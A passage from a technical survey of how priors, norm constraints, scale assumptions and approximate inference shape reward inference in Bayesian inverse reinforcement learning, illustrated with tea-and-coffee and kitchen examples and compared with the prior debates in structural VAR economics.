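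Researchers still use Gaussian priors. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used one to test a new approximation to the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each. The approximation's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for a sampling method that needs more computation. The true rewards in these grids also came from a Gaussian distribution, so the result is good evidence that the approximation is accurate but no evidence that real rewards are Gaussian.

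### Is tea good, or is coffee bad?

Suppose the data have established that tea is better than coffee by d. The equivalent rewards form a line of pairs (m + d/2, m − d/2), where m is the mean of the two rewards, and the within-class prior at each point is proportional to p(m + d/2) × p(m − d/2).

For the Gaussian, this product is proportional to exp(−m²/σ²), which is largest at m = 0. The most probable rewards are therefore d/2 for tea and −d/2 for coffee.

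The Laplace prior's density depends on |r₁| + |r₂|. This sum equals d everywhere between (d, 0) and (0, −d), because moving from the first point to the second lowers |r₁| by as much as it raises |r₂|. The density is therefore constant on that stretch, and it falls off as exp(−2|m|/b) beyond either end. Although the Laplace prior is intended to favour rewards of zero, here it gives "tea is good and coffee is neutral" and "tea is neutral and coffee is bad" the same density as any mixture of the two.

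Within its bounds, the uniform prior assigns equal density to every point on the line, so it doesn't favour any particular account of why the person chooses tea.

For d between 0 and 1, the density under the Beta prior on [0, 1] goes to infinity at both ends of the line, (d, 0) and (1, 1 − d). The prior therefore favours rewards close to those where coffee is worth 0 or tea is worth the maximum of 1. With d = 0.5, the tenths of the line at the two ends together contain 42% of the probability.

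The table gives the resulting probabilities for d = 1, where "good" means a reward above zero. The Beta prior here ranges from 0 to 2 so that a difference of 1 fits.

| Prior | Most favoured pairs (tea, coffee) | Tea good, coffee bad | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | Around (0.5, −0.5) | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Laplace, b = 1 | Anywhere from (1, 0) to (0, −1) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
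| Uniform, −2 to 2 | Anywhere from (2, 1) to (−1, −2) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Beta(½, ½), 0 to 2 | Near (1, 0) and (2, 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The Gaussian, Laplace and uniform priors all give the same average reward on this line, (0.5, −0.5), because each is symmetric around zero. An analyst can't tell from that average alone which of the three was used. The Beta prior gives a different average, (1.5, 0.5).

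With a third option, the Laplace prior does favour zeros. Suppose coffee and cocoa are equally good and tea is better by d. Among rewards with these differences, the sum of absolute values is smallest when the middle reward is zero, so the density peaks at (d, 0, 0) for tea, coffee and cocoa. If tea is worse than the others by d, the peak is at (−d, 0, 0). The Laplace prior therefore favours rewards where the typical option is neutral and the one that differs is good or bad. The Gaussian prior instead favours rewards that average zero, so its density peaks at (2d/3, −d/3, −d/3) when tea is the best.

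### Rewards that vary together

All these priors treat rewards as independent. A Gaussian prior can have any mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the derivation above then needs only a different measure of distance. The centre of the within-class prior is the reward in the class that minimises

(R − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − μ)

If the columns of a matrix B span U, the covariance inside the class is B(BᵀΣ⁻¹B)⁻¹Bᵀ. An analyst with a rough guess at the reward can use that guess as the prior mean μ. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) gives both this and ease of calculation as reasons for choosing Gaussian priors.

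The prior correlation ρ between the rewards for tea and coffee can determine whether coffee's expected reward is positive or negative. Earlier, with no correlation, prior standard deviations of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee and d = 1 gave expected rewards of 0.8 and −0.2. These become 1 and 0 when ρ = 0.5, and 1.33 and 0.33 when ρ = 0.8. An analyst who assumes a correlation above 0.5, because people who like one hot drink tend to like the other, will therefore conclude that this person likes coffee. If both standard deviations equal σ, a positive correlation leaves the centre at (d/2, −d/2) but increases the variance of m from σ²/2 to σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

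*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) minimises the same expression for a perfectly optimal demonstrator. Requiring the observed policy to be optimal imposes linear inequalities on R, so finding the most probable reward is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. But zero reward satisfies all these inequalities, so with μ = 0 the method would return zero, or values as close to zero as the constraints allow. The result therefore depends heavily on the analyst's guess μ.

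Ramachandran and Amir built correlation into a prior for adventure games. An agent explores a dungeon, looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours should often have similar rewards, since a locked door makes no difference to someone already picking up the treasure. They borrowed a formula from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

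P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours affect each other, and H sets whether rewards tend to be high or low. With the signs as printed, a positive J makes neighbours with similar rewards less probable, so J must be negative to serve the stated purpose. The rewards must also be bounded, because for any nonzero J the density grows without limit in some direction.

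If we treat tea and coffee as neighbours, with J = −1, H = 0 and rewards between −2 and 2, the within-class prior for d = 1 is proportional to exp(m²), where m is the mean of the two rewards. It is about nine times as dense at each end of the line as in the middle. This prior encourages neighbours to have similar rewards by favouring pairs that are both high or both low, whereas a correlated Gaussian with equal variances still peaks at (d/2, −d/2). A non-zero H favours one end over the other.

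"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the Ising prior on games generated by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. In problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the rewards inferred with this prior were significantly closer to the true rewards than those inferred with uniform and Gaussian priors. This distance includes errors in choosing among equivalent rewards as well as errors in identifying the right set of equivalent rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a prior with suitable structure can help, but not how much of the gain would remain with unlimited demonstrations.

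### Learning which features matter

A Gaussian process extends the correlated Gaussian to any number of states. A function called a kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states, usually from how similar their features are. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use the kernel

k(x, x') = v exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²)

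where x and x' are the feature values of two states, v is the overall variance and λᵢ is the weight on feature i. If λᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the reward. If it is large, states that differ in the feature can have very different rewards. The algorithm learns the weights together with the rewards, with a penalty of Σ log(λᵢ + 1) that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It returns the single most probable combination it finds, so it has a Bayesian prior but doesn't compute a posterior distribution.

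When the kernel is learned from data, the rule that data never change the within-class prior still holds for the full prior, which averages over all possible kernels. Learning the class provides evidence about the kernel, and the kernel affects the distribution inside the class. In the drinks example, if σ were unknown, a large d would suggest a large σ and so a wider spread for m.

Levine and colleagues' main test used a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects. The true reward depended on only two of the colours. It was positive in cells close to objects of both colours, negative in cells close to only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including in new grids with different object positions. A model that treated the reward as a weighted sum of features did worse, although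 a Laplace prior on its weights improved it.

Levine and colleagues' highway simulator provides better evidence about equivalent rewards. The demonstrator drove fast except near police vehicles. The Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods on the demonstration roads, but much better on new roads. The assumed structure thus helped choose among rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour on the original roads. Levine and colleagues chose test problems that are hard for weighted sums, and they expect the simpler method to do about as well when the right features are already known.

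### Rewards that are mostly zero

A spike-and-slab prior, designed for quantities that are mostly zero, makes each reward exactly zero with probability w and otherwise draws it from a wide distribution. With w = 0.5 and a standard Gaussian as the slab, the reward pair within the class d = 1 is (1, 0) with probability 34%, (0, −1) with probability 34%, and a pair in which neither reward is zero with probability 31%. Raising w to 0.9 changes these to 48%, 48% and 5%. The Laplace prior doesn't favour the pairs containing a zero in this way when there are two options. The spike-and-slab prior still doesn't settle whether tea is good or coffee is bad, because it makes (1, 0) and (0, −1) equally probable.

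The horseshoe prior approximates the spike with a continuous distribution. *Horseshoe priors for edge-preserving linear Bayesian inversion* (2022) defines each quantity as Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to its own factor s times a factor shared by all the quantities. The density of s is proportional to 1/(1 + s²), so many of the individual factors are small and a few are very large. For the drinks, this puts sharp peaks at (d, 0) and (0, −d).

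In *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, Piironen and Vehtari (2017) warn that the horseshoe barely shrinks the largest values, which causes trouble when the data identify them only weakly. Their example is a logistic regression in which the predictors separate the outcomes perfectly. The softmax with two actions is a logistic regression, and a person who chooses tea over coffee fifty times out of fifty produces this kind of data, so the inferred preference for tea could become very large. The paper's regularised horseshoe limits the width of the slab to prevent this.

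Work on rewards has mostly used sparsity in other forms, such as Levine and colleagues' penalty on feature weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimisation to find rewards that change rarely over time or depend on few features, but returns no posterior. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) uses an explicitly sparse distribution over rewards, which draws a random number of goal states, gives each a random weight, and sets the reward to zero everywhere else. The paper trains agents in advance to handle many possible rewards, so it has no demonstrator. As a prior for planning problems, its distribution still matches Ramachandran and Amir's description of a few goals better than their own Beta prior does.

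### An unknown number of rewards

Nonparametric priors let the number of reward functions depend on the data. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Michini and How divide a demonstration into pieces and explain each with a simple reward that represents a subgoal. Their prior over the divisions is a Chinese restaurant process, in which each new piece joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. Choi and Kim apply a closely related prior, the Dirichlet process mixture, to demonstrations by several people with different rewards.

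These priors describe how behaviour is grouped. The reward for each group is drawn from a second distribution, called the base distribution, which determines the within-class prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses independent standard Gaussians for the weights on 16 features, so the prior within each group is again centred on the smallest-norm weights.

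Their experiment shows that a method can tell experts apart without recovering their reward weights accurately. It mixed twenty demonstrations from two simulated experts, one who liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and one with the opposite tastes. The method found that there were two experts and assigned every demonstration to the right one. But after rescaling to unit length, the inferred weights were on average 1.36 away from the true ones, almost as far apart as unit vectors at right angles (1.41). The grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrations gave no evidence about the weight for the nearest object being blue. That weight keeps its Gaussian prior, which must account for at least part of the error.

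### Weighing one class against another

A prior over rewards also determines p(φ), the probability of each class. In the drinks example, the Gaussian prior with σ = 1 makes a difference of 1 between tea and coffee 7.4 times as probable as a difference of 3. The ratio is 3.7 for the Laplace prior with b = 1 and 3 for the uniform prior between −2 and 2. If the true difference is 3, about twelve mornings of choices will typically offset the Gaussian prior's factor of 7.4. After fifty mornings, the evidence favours 3 over 1 by about 5,000 to 1, so it hardly matters which of these priors the analyst used.

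In larger problems, it can be harder to see which classes the prior favours. Suppose a person can go through one of two doors. Behind the left door they can take the only item there, and behind the right door they can take one of nine. Each door and each item has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. This uniform prior over rewards favours going through the right door, which is the better choice in about 78% of cases because the best of nine items is usually better than a single one.

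In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that the uniform prior can favour some policies over others in this way, for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. They call this a bias and propose priors without it. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, their prior is uniform over all rewards whose optimal values and optimal advantages stay within chosen limits. It gives equal weight to every policy in which no action's probability is too close to zero. The weights are equal in the demonstrator's own environment but may differ in another.

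It is debatable whether a prior should be flat over policies. Someone who thinks the ten items have unrelated values should expect the person to go right. More importantly, Lazzati and Metelli define their criterion for a demonstrator whose policy is known, so the relative weights of the classes no longer matter. Their prior then differs from the usual uniform prior only in how it spreads probability inside the class. Since they bound V* symmetrically around zero, the average reward in the class is the optimal advantage, A*. For the drinks, this is (0, −d), compared with (d/2, −d/2) under the usual uniform prior. The change was intended to remove a bias between policies, but it also makes tea neutral on average and coffee bad, which data can't correct.

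The same distinction casts doubt on an older explanation of why one method did better than another. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) compared their method with Ramachandran and Amir's on random decision problems and mazes. Their method, which used a uniform prior on [0, 1] for each reward and a separate prior for β, produced much better policies. They suspected that the older method suffered from a "very restrictive prior". But they judged the policies in the demonstrator's own environment, where equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies. A bad prior could therefore have done harm only through the weight it gave each class of equivalent rewards, and that harm should have faded with longer demonstrations. Yet the older method improved less than theirs as the data grew. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version of the older method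 also left out the denominator of the softmax, and the resulting bias towards large rewards seems a more likely cause of its worse results.

An analyst can also specify the two parts of the prior separately. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that a prior on how close the demonstrator is to optimal is more natural than a formula such as the softmax. They use a prior over policies, which the data update, and a distribution over rewards for each policy, which the data never change. This is the decomposition from the previous section, with the policy as φ.

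To construct the distribution for a given policy, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw a number ε from a prior that usually favours small values. They then take all rewards under which the policy loses at most ε compared with the best one, and spread probability over them according to some measure λ. A reward's density relative to λ therefore depends only on how much the policy loses under it. For any policy, the zero reward shares the highest density with every other reward that makes the policy exactly optimal. Only λ distinguishes between those rewards, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf leave the choice of λ to the analyst.

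## Bounds, norms and scale as hidden priors

Besides an explicit prior, most methods for inferring rewards impose constraints, such as a maximum reward or a fixed total size, to make the problem well posed. A constraint gives zero probability to every reward that violates it, so it is part of the prior, although papers usually present it as a technical condition. Constraints affect which of several equivalent rewards is most probable, and some also limit the behaviour the model can explain.

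### Four common constraints

The uniform prior of Ramachandran and Amir, between −Rmax and Rmax, fills a box with one dimension for each state.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Niekum, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and fixes the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) at 1. Brown and Niekum want an upper bound on a policy's regret, but doubling a reward doubles the regret without changing which policy is optimal, so no finite bound exists until the scale is fixed. They write that the constraint excludes only the all-zero reward, because any other reward can be rescaled to satisfy it. This is true if the demonstrator is optimal, but their likelihood is a softmax with a fixed rationality parameter, so rescaling a reward changes the behaviour it predicts.

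*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes the L2 norm of the reward weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns rewards for Atari video games from ranked demonstrations. A neural network first reduces the screen to 64 features, and the method then samples the 64 weights with the norm and β both set to 1. In the paper's tests on small grids, the true weights come from the L1 ball and β is 50.

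Both papers, like Ramachandran and Amir's, also make the reward depend only on the state. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually set the reward of one action in each state to zero instead.

### Corners and axes

If a perfect demonstrator always chooses tea, we learn only that tea is better than coffee. The ratio of the two rewards corresponds to a direction in the plane of reward pairs. A uniform prior over a box gives more probability to directions near its corners, because the box extends further towards them than towards the middles of its sides.

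The density of a direction u, written as a vector of length 1, comes from adding up the prior along the ray from the origin:

p(u) ∝ ∫ p(ru) rⁿ⁻¹ dr

Here n is the number of rewards and r is the distance from the origin. The change of variables introduces the factor rⁿ⁻¹ because the cross-section of a thin cone around u grows as rⁿ⁻¹. If the prior is uniform inside some region and zero outside, the integral equals ρ(u)ⁿ/n, where ρ(u) is the distance to the region's edge in direction u.

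For the box, that distance is Rmax along an axis and √n × Rmax towards a corner, so diagonal directions have (√n)ⁿ = n^(n/2) times the density of axis directions. The ratio is 2 for two rewards, 5.2 for three and 100,000 for ten. The prior therefore favours rewards that have the same size in every state, whatever their signs, over rewards that are zero in all but one state.

The L1 ball has its corners on the axes. Its edge is at distance 1 along an axis and 1/√n along a diagonal, so the density is now higher along the axes, by the same ratio. In Brown and Niekum's grids, which have eight features, a reward that depends on one feature has 4,096 times the density of a reward that weights all eight equally. The L2 ball is round, so every direction has the same density.

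These constraints are closely related to the priors in the previous section. Brown and Niekum sample uniformly from the surface where the L1 norm is 1 by drawing each weight from a Laplace distribution and dividing by the sum of the absolute values. A uniform prior on this surface therefore has the same distribution of directions as a Laplace prior, but with the L1 norm fixed. A uniform prior on the surface where the L2 norm is 1 is related to a Gaussian prior in the same way.

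For the person who always chooses tea, the probability that one drink is nearly neutral, with a reward less than a fifth the size of the other's, is 20% under the box, 25% under the L2 norm and 33% under the L1 norm. In larger problems, the density ratios exaggerate the difference between these priors, because very few directions lie close to an axis. With eight weights, the largest accounts on average for 34% of the total absolute weight under the L1 norm and 23% under the box. The L1 constraint therefore favours sparse rewards, although a typical draw isn't sparse.

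### A parallel dispute in economics

Economists have argued for a decade about a similar prior. *Uncertain Identification* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella, 2017) gives a small example in which shocks to labour demand and supply drive the growth of employment and wages. The data determine the covariance of the two series, but many pairs of shocks, which differ by a rotation, would produce the same covariance. The rotation specifies one pair within this equivalence class. Economists commonly use a uniform prior over rotations.

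If the rotation has angle θ and employment growth has standard deviation σ, the effect of a demand shock on employment is σ cos θ. A uniform prior on θ gives this effect a density with the same U shape as the Beta(½, ½) prior, and effects of at least 90% of the largest possible size have a probability of 29%. With three variables, the prior on a single effect is flat, and with more than three it peaks at zero. Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) warned in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* that a prior that is uninformative about rotations can be informative about the effects that economists care about. Giacomini and colleagues likewise warn that a seemingly uninformative prior can give spuriously informative results.

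The same formula applies to the weights in Bayesian REX, since each is one coordinate of a random point on a sphere. With 64 weights, a single weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.125, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds 0.5 is about 1 in 45,000. A prior that treats all directions equally therefore puts nearly all its probability on rewards in which no single feature dominates.

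Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) dispute the warning in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*. In the working-paper version (2023), they prove that a uniform prior over rotations is necessary and sufficient for a uniform joint prior over the vector of effects in the identified set. This doesn't contradict the calculation above. A point can be uniform on a circle while neither of its coordinates is uniform, so no prior here can be uniform over every quantity of interest at once.

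Inoue and Kilian, in *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, consider the concern important but reject the way critics usually demonstrate it, which is to plot the distribution of effects given the estimated covariance. They object that this distribution is not the prior, since the estimate comes from the data. They are right if the question is what the analyst believed beforehand. But Moon and Schorfheide proved that the distribution given the identified part is what remains after unlimited data, so it is the right one for seeing how the prior affects the final answer.

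Sign restrictions can also make a prior lopsided. In *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026) revisit a later paper in which Baumeister and Hamilton criticised the lopsided priors behind nearly a hundred studies. They trace the asymmetry to a sign restriction that the critique did not acknowledge. In the labour example, the prior on the effect is symmetric around zero without restrictions. If higher wages never raise the demand for labour or reduce its supply, and employment and wage growth have a correlation of 0.71, the angle must lie between 0° and 45° and the effect between 0.71σ and σ. A uniform prior on the remaining angles then puts 70% of the probability in the upper half of the effect's range.

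### What a norm implies about tea and coffee

With a softmax demonstrator and a known β, behaviour determines the difference d between the rewards for tea and coffee but not their midpoint m. A norm depends on both, so fixing it links m to d, even though the demonstrator's choices give no evidence of such a link.

If the L1 norm is 1 and d is between 0 and 1, only two reward pairs remain, one with m = ½, where the person likes both drinks, and one with m = −½, where they dislike both. At d = 1, the largest difference the norm allows, every pair from (1, 0) to (0, −1) satisfies the constraint. The table shows which pairs remain after unlimited data when β is 1. In the last column, only the final row can match the person's behaviour, so the other rows show the closest fit.

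| Constraint | Tea on 62% of mornings | Tea on 73% | Tea on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, −1 to 1 | From (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, −1) | From (1, 0) to (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| L1 norm = 1 | (0.75, 0.25) or (−0.25, −0.75) | From (1, 0) to (0, −1) | From (1, 0) to (0, −1) |
| L2 norm = 1 | (0.91, 0.41) or (−0.41, −0.91) | (1, 0) or (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Coffee = 0 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.94, 0) |

Under the L2 norm, someone who chooses tea on 62% of mornings must like both drinks or dislike both. At 73%, they must be exactly neutral about one of the drinks. Above 73%, they must like tea and dislike coffee. These conclusions about coffee depend entirely on the norm.

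The same thing can happen in larger problems. Every cell in Brown and Niekum's grids has exactly one of the eight features, so adding the same number to all eight weights raises every reward equally. In their task without terminal states, this leaves behaviour unchanged but changes the L1 norm of the weights.

Bayesian REX also requires the worst-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. (The printed formula requires an exponential to be negative, which is impossible, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Brown and colleagues argue that this condition only shifts the range of returns, because such shifts don't affect the ranking likelihood. But the features and the norm are fixed, so the method usually can't add a constant to every return. Reversing the signs of all the weights reverses the sign of the return, so the condition excludes half of the possible weight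 vectors. The rest tend to give positive rewards per frame, which favours long games. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acted lasted 99,994 steps and had a higher average predicted return than the best trained policy, although it scored nothing. The condition may have contributed to this, but the paper doesn't report a run without it.

### Rewards that depend on the state only

A reward that depends only on the state excludes penalties on actions, such as one for the effort of walking to the kitchen. Brown and colleagues give two advantages of this restriction. They cite a proof by Fu and colleagues that a reward must have this form to be disentangled from the environment's dynamics, and note that such a reward can also serve as the potential in reward shaping.

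This constraint excludes some behaviour altogether, which a prior that only chooses within a class does not do. In the earlier case of 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free numbers. A state-only reward has 10, and at most 9 of them affect the policy, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Most policies that a softmax demonstrator could follow therefore have no state-only explanation.

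The earlier kitchen and hallway example, in which only staying in the kitchen has a reward, is one of these. In the kitchen, staying is better than leaving by 1.9, so with β at 1 the person stays 87% of the time. In the hallway, going to the kitchen is better than staying by 0.9, so they go 71% of the time. Under a state-only reward, both choices depend on the same comparison between being in the kitchen next and being in the hallway next, so the two percentages must be equal. With the same number of observations in each room, the best fit is 79% for both. With enough data, an analyst can detect this error by comparing the model's predictions with the observed choices, which is impossible for an error inside a class.

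The constraint doesn't always remove the ambiguity, either. In a theorem that Kang restates, the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant only if no function of the state other than a constant can be used for shaping. A function Φ can be used if its expected value at the next step is the same whichever action the agent takes. Suppose the state includes the weather, which doesn't depend on what a person drinks. We can then add any function of the weather to the reward without changing the person's behaviour. We can't learn from their drinks whether they like sunshine, so the prior alone determines the answer.

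### Setting one action's reward to zero

Dynamic discrete choice models usually remove the ambiguity completely. The analyst picks one action in each state, called the anchor, and assumes its reward is known, usually zero. Kang's example is Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine.

The behaviour then determines every other reward. Let a₀ be the anchor, π the demonstrator's policy, and Q and V the values in Kang's model, which account for future shocks. With shocks of unit scale, the calculation has three steps:

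1. Differences in log probability give differences in value: log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).
2. Since the anchor has zero reward, V(s) = γ × (expected V of the next state after a₀) − log π(a₀ | s). With γ below 1, these equations have a single solution for V.
3. V and the log probabilities give Q for every action. Subtracting γ times the expected V of the next state leaves the reward.

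Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction". This is correct for behaviour, since exactly one reward function in every class satisfies the anchor. With 10 states, the anchor fixes 10 numbers, the same number of dimensions that shaping leaves free. As a prior, however, the anchor puts all the probability in each class on that one reward function.

Different anchors give very different descriptions of the same person. If moving between rooms is the anchor, the rewards stay as they were in the example, with 1 for staying in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. If staying put is the anchor, staying in the kitchen is worth 0, going there is worth 9, and leaving is worth −10. Both reward functions predict 87% and 71%, but the first describes someone who enjoys being in the kitchen, while the second describes someone who is indifferent to being there but gets a large reward for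 arriving and a larger penalty for leaving. If the analyst also limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the second version is impossible.

An anchor is reasonable when the analyst knows the reward it fixes. For buses, a price list gives the cost of a new engine. The analyst has no such source for the reward of staying in a hallway, so setting it to zero is an assumption, which can matter when someone reuses the estimated rewards in another environment.

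### A prior on scale is a prior on rationality

If we write a reward function as a size k times a direction u of norm 1, the softmax probabilities depend only on u and the product βk. If either β or k is fixed at 1, the demonstrator's consistency depends on the other alone. Fixing both determines in advance how consistent the demonstrator can be.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds the same product in a model where an agent starts from default probabilities and shifts them towards better options. The logarithm of the ratio of an option's new probability to its default probability equals α, which plays the role of β, times the sum of the option's reward and future value, measured from a baseline. The observed probabilities determine only this product.

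In the table above, with β at 1, no reward in the box can make the probability of choosing tea higher than 88%. The limits are 80% for the L2 norm and 73% for the L1 norm. If someone chooses tea on 95% of mornings, the best fit in the box is the corner (1, −1). With enough data, the posterior concentrates there, which implies that the person dislikes coffee as much as the model allows. A reward that no data can determine now seems to be known exactly, because no other reward in the box fits the person's consistency as well.

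A larger β removes the misfit but still affects the answer. The next table uses the same person and the same uniform box from −1 to 1, with unlimited data.

| Assumed β | Inferred difference d | Possible rewards for coffee | Probability that coffee is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (the maximum) | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.98 | −1 to 0.02 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.29 | −1 to 0.71 | 59% |
| 50 | 0.06 | −1 to 0.94 | 52% |

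The last three rows all predict tea on exactly 95% of mornings, so observing more of these choices cannot tell them apart. If the demonstrator is more rational, a smaller difference in reward explains the same consistency, which leaves more room in the box to move both rewards up or down together. The conclusion about whether this person probably dislikes coffee therefore depends on an assumption about how often people make mistakes.

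Brown and Niekum's experiments show that results can be sensitive to β, which they write as c. They report that earlier papers used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators. In one test, the simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds on regret, but at c = 50 the bounds were often too low. They explain that with c = 50 the model treats the demonstrations as optimal and so overfits to the noise.

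The fixed norm may have made this worse. If the scale were free, the posterior could account for the mistakes by shrinking all the rewards. With the L1 norm fixed at 1, it can only make the eight weights closer to equal, which shrinks the differences between cells and therefore the calculated regret. The true rewards keep their differences, so the calculated bound can be too low.

Brown and Niekum also remove repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. But under a softmax, the frequency of each action is the evidence about βk. Removing repeats reduces a record of 95 teas and 5 coffees to one of each, and the likelihood is then highest when the two rewards are equal.

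The units of the features also matter. In Bayesian REX, the log-odds that a person ranks one trajectory above another equal β times the difference in their returns. With the L2 norm of the reward weights fixed at 1, the log-odds can't exceed β times the distance between the two trajectories' summed features, so doubling every feature has the same effect as doubling β. In Beam Rider, the average predicted returns of the weakest and strongest trained policies were 17.1 and 57.6. A difference that large makes a mistaken ranking practically impossible at β = 1, so β = 1 describes a nearly perfect judge here, but somebody who often picks the worse drink in the drinks example.

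Discrete choice models fix only one of the two factors in βk. Kang sets the scale of the random shocks to one, so the behaviour can determine the size of the rewards, measured in units of the shocks.

If the analyst instead gives both factors a prior, the data determine log β + log k and the prior divides the sum between them, just as it divided d between tea and coffee. Suppose the two logarithms have independent normal priors with equal variances. If a person turns out to be four times as consistent as expected, the analyst will attribute a factor of two to rationality and another to stronger preferences. Scale does not change which policy is best for a single known reward function, but it affects choices that average over several reward functions or guard against the worst of them.

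### A maximum reward that shrinks as the problem grows

Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly if the largest allowed reward, Rmax, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this is "not really a restriction", because one can rescale the posterior-mean reward afterwards without changing its optimal policy.

That is true of any given reward function, but the posterior mean found with a small Rmax is not a smaller copy of the one found with a large Rmax. Dividing all rewards by N has the same effect on the softmax as dividing β by N. Using Rmax = 1/N and multiplying the posterior mean by N therefore gives the same answer as using Rmax = 1 with β/N. In a problem with N = 1,000 states, an analyst who sets Rmax = 1/N in effect assumes that the demonstrator is a thousand times less rational than one who sets Rmax = 1 with the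 same β.

At a fixed β, this limits what the data can show. Q* always lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). With two actions, one observed choice can therefore change the relative odds of two reward functions by a factor of at most

exp(2β Rmax / (1 − γ))

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and Rmax is 1/N, where N is the number of states. For N = 1,000, one observed choice can change the odds between two candidate rewards by a factor of at most exp(0.02), or about 1.02. With one choice per state, as the proof assumes, the whole record can change the odds by at most exp(20), or about 500 million, whatever the value of N. That would be ample evidence for deciding between two candidates, but the number of unknown rewards grows with N and the limit on the evidence does not.

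The limit Rmax can also change the policy. Suppose a person chose tea over coffee on 60 of 100 mornings, and cake over biscuits on all of 10 afternoons. The four rewards have independent uniform priors, and β is 1. With Rmax = 1, the posterior-mean difference is about 0.4 for tea over coffee and 1.3 for cake over biscuits. With Rmax = 1/100, the differences are 0.07 and 0.03 after multiplying by 100, so the order reverses. Shrinking Rmax has the same effect as shrinking β, and when β is very small, the estimate depends on how many more times the person chose one item than the other (20 for tea, 10 for cake) and hardly at all on how consistent they were. An assistant that can provide only one of the two favourites would bring cake under the first prior and tea under the second.

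Multiplying β by N as well restores the original posterior. But Ramachandran and Amir's bound on the number of sampling steps grows exponentially with βN × Rmax. This product stays constant if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N while β is fixed, but grows in proportion to N if β rises to compensate. The bound therefore guarantees fast sampling only without the increase in β, when the demonstrator's choices are nearly uninformative.

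## How approximate inference alters the prior's effect

Except in very small problems, analysts can't calculate the posterior exactly, so they use an algorithm that approximates it with samples or a simpler distribution. Errors about the identified part of the reward usually lead to wrong predictions of behaviour, but errors in how probability is divided among equivalent rewards don't. An algorithm can therefore give too much probability to some equivalent rewards without anybody noticing, much as if the analyst had chosen a different prior.

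### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It wanders through the space of rewards and, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It moves on a grid with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random reward function R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π with policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm.
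2. Pick a random neighbour R̃, which differs from R by δ in the reward of one state.
3. Compute the value of every action under R̃ for an agent that otherwise keeps following π. This takes only a system of linear equations.
4. If some action now beats the one π chooses, run policy iteration again from π, which usually takes a few steps.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, P(R̃)/P(R)), where P is the posterior density. Otherwise stay at R.
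6. Return to step 2.

The likelihoods of two equivalent rewards cancel in step 5, which leaves the ratio of their prior densities. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it therefore reproduces the prior's distribution over the rewards within an equivalence class.

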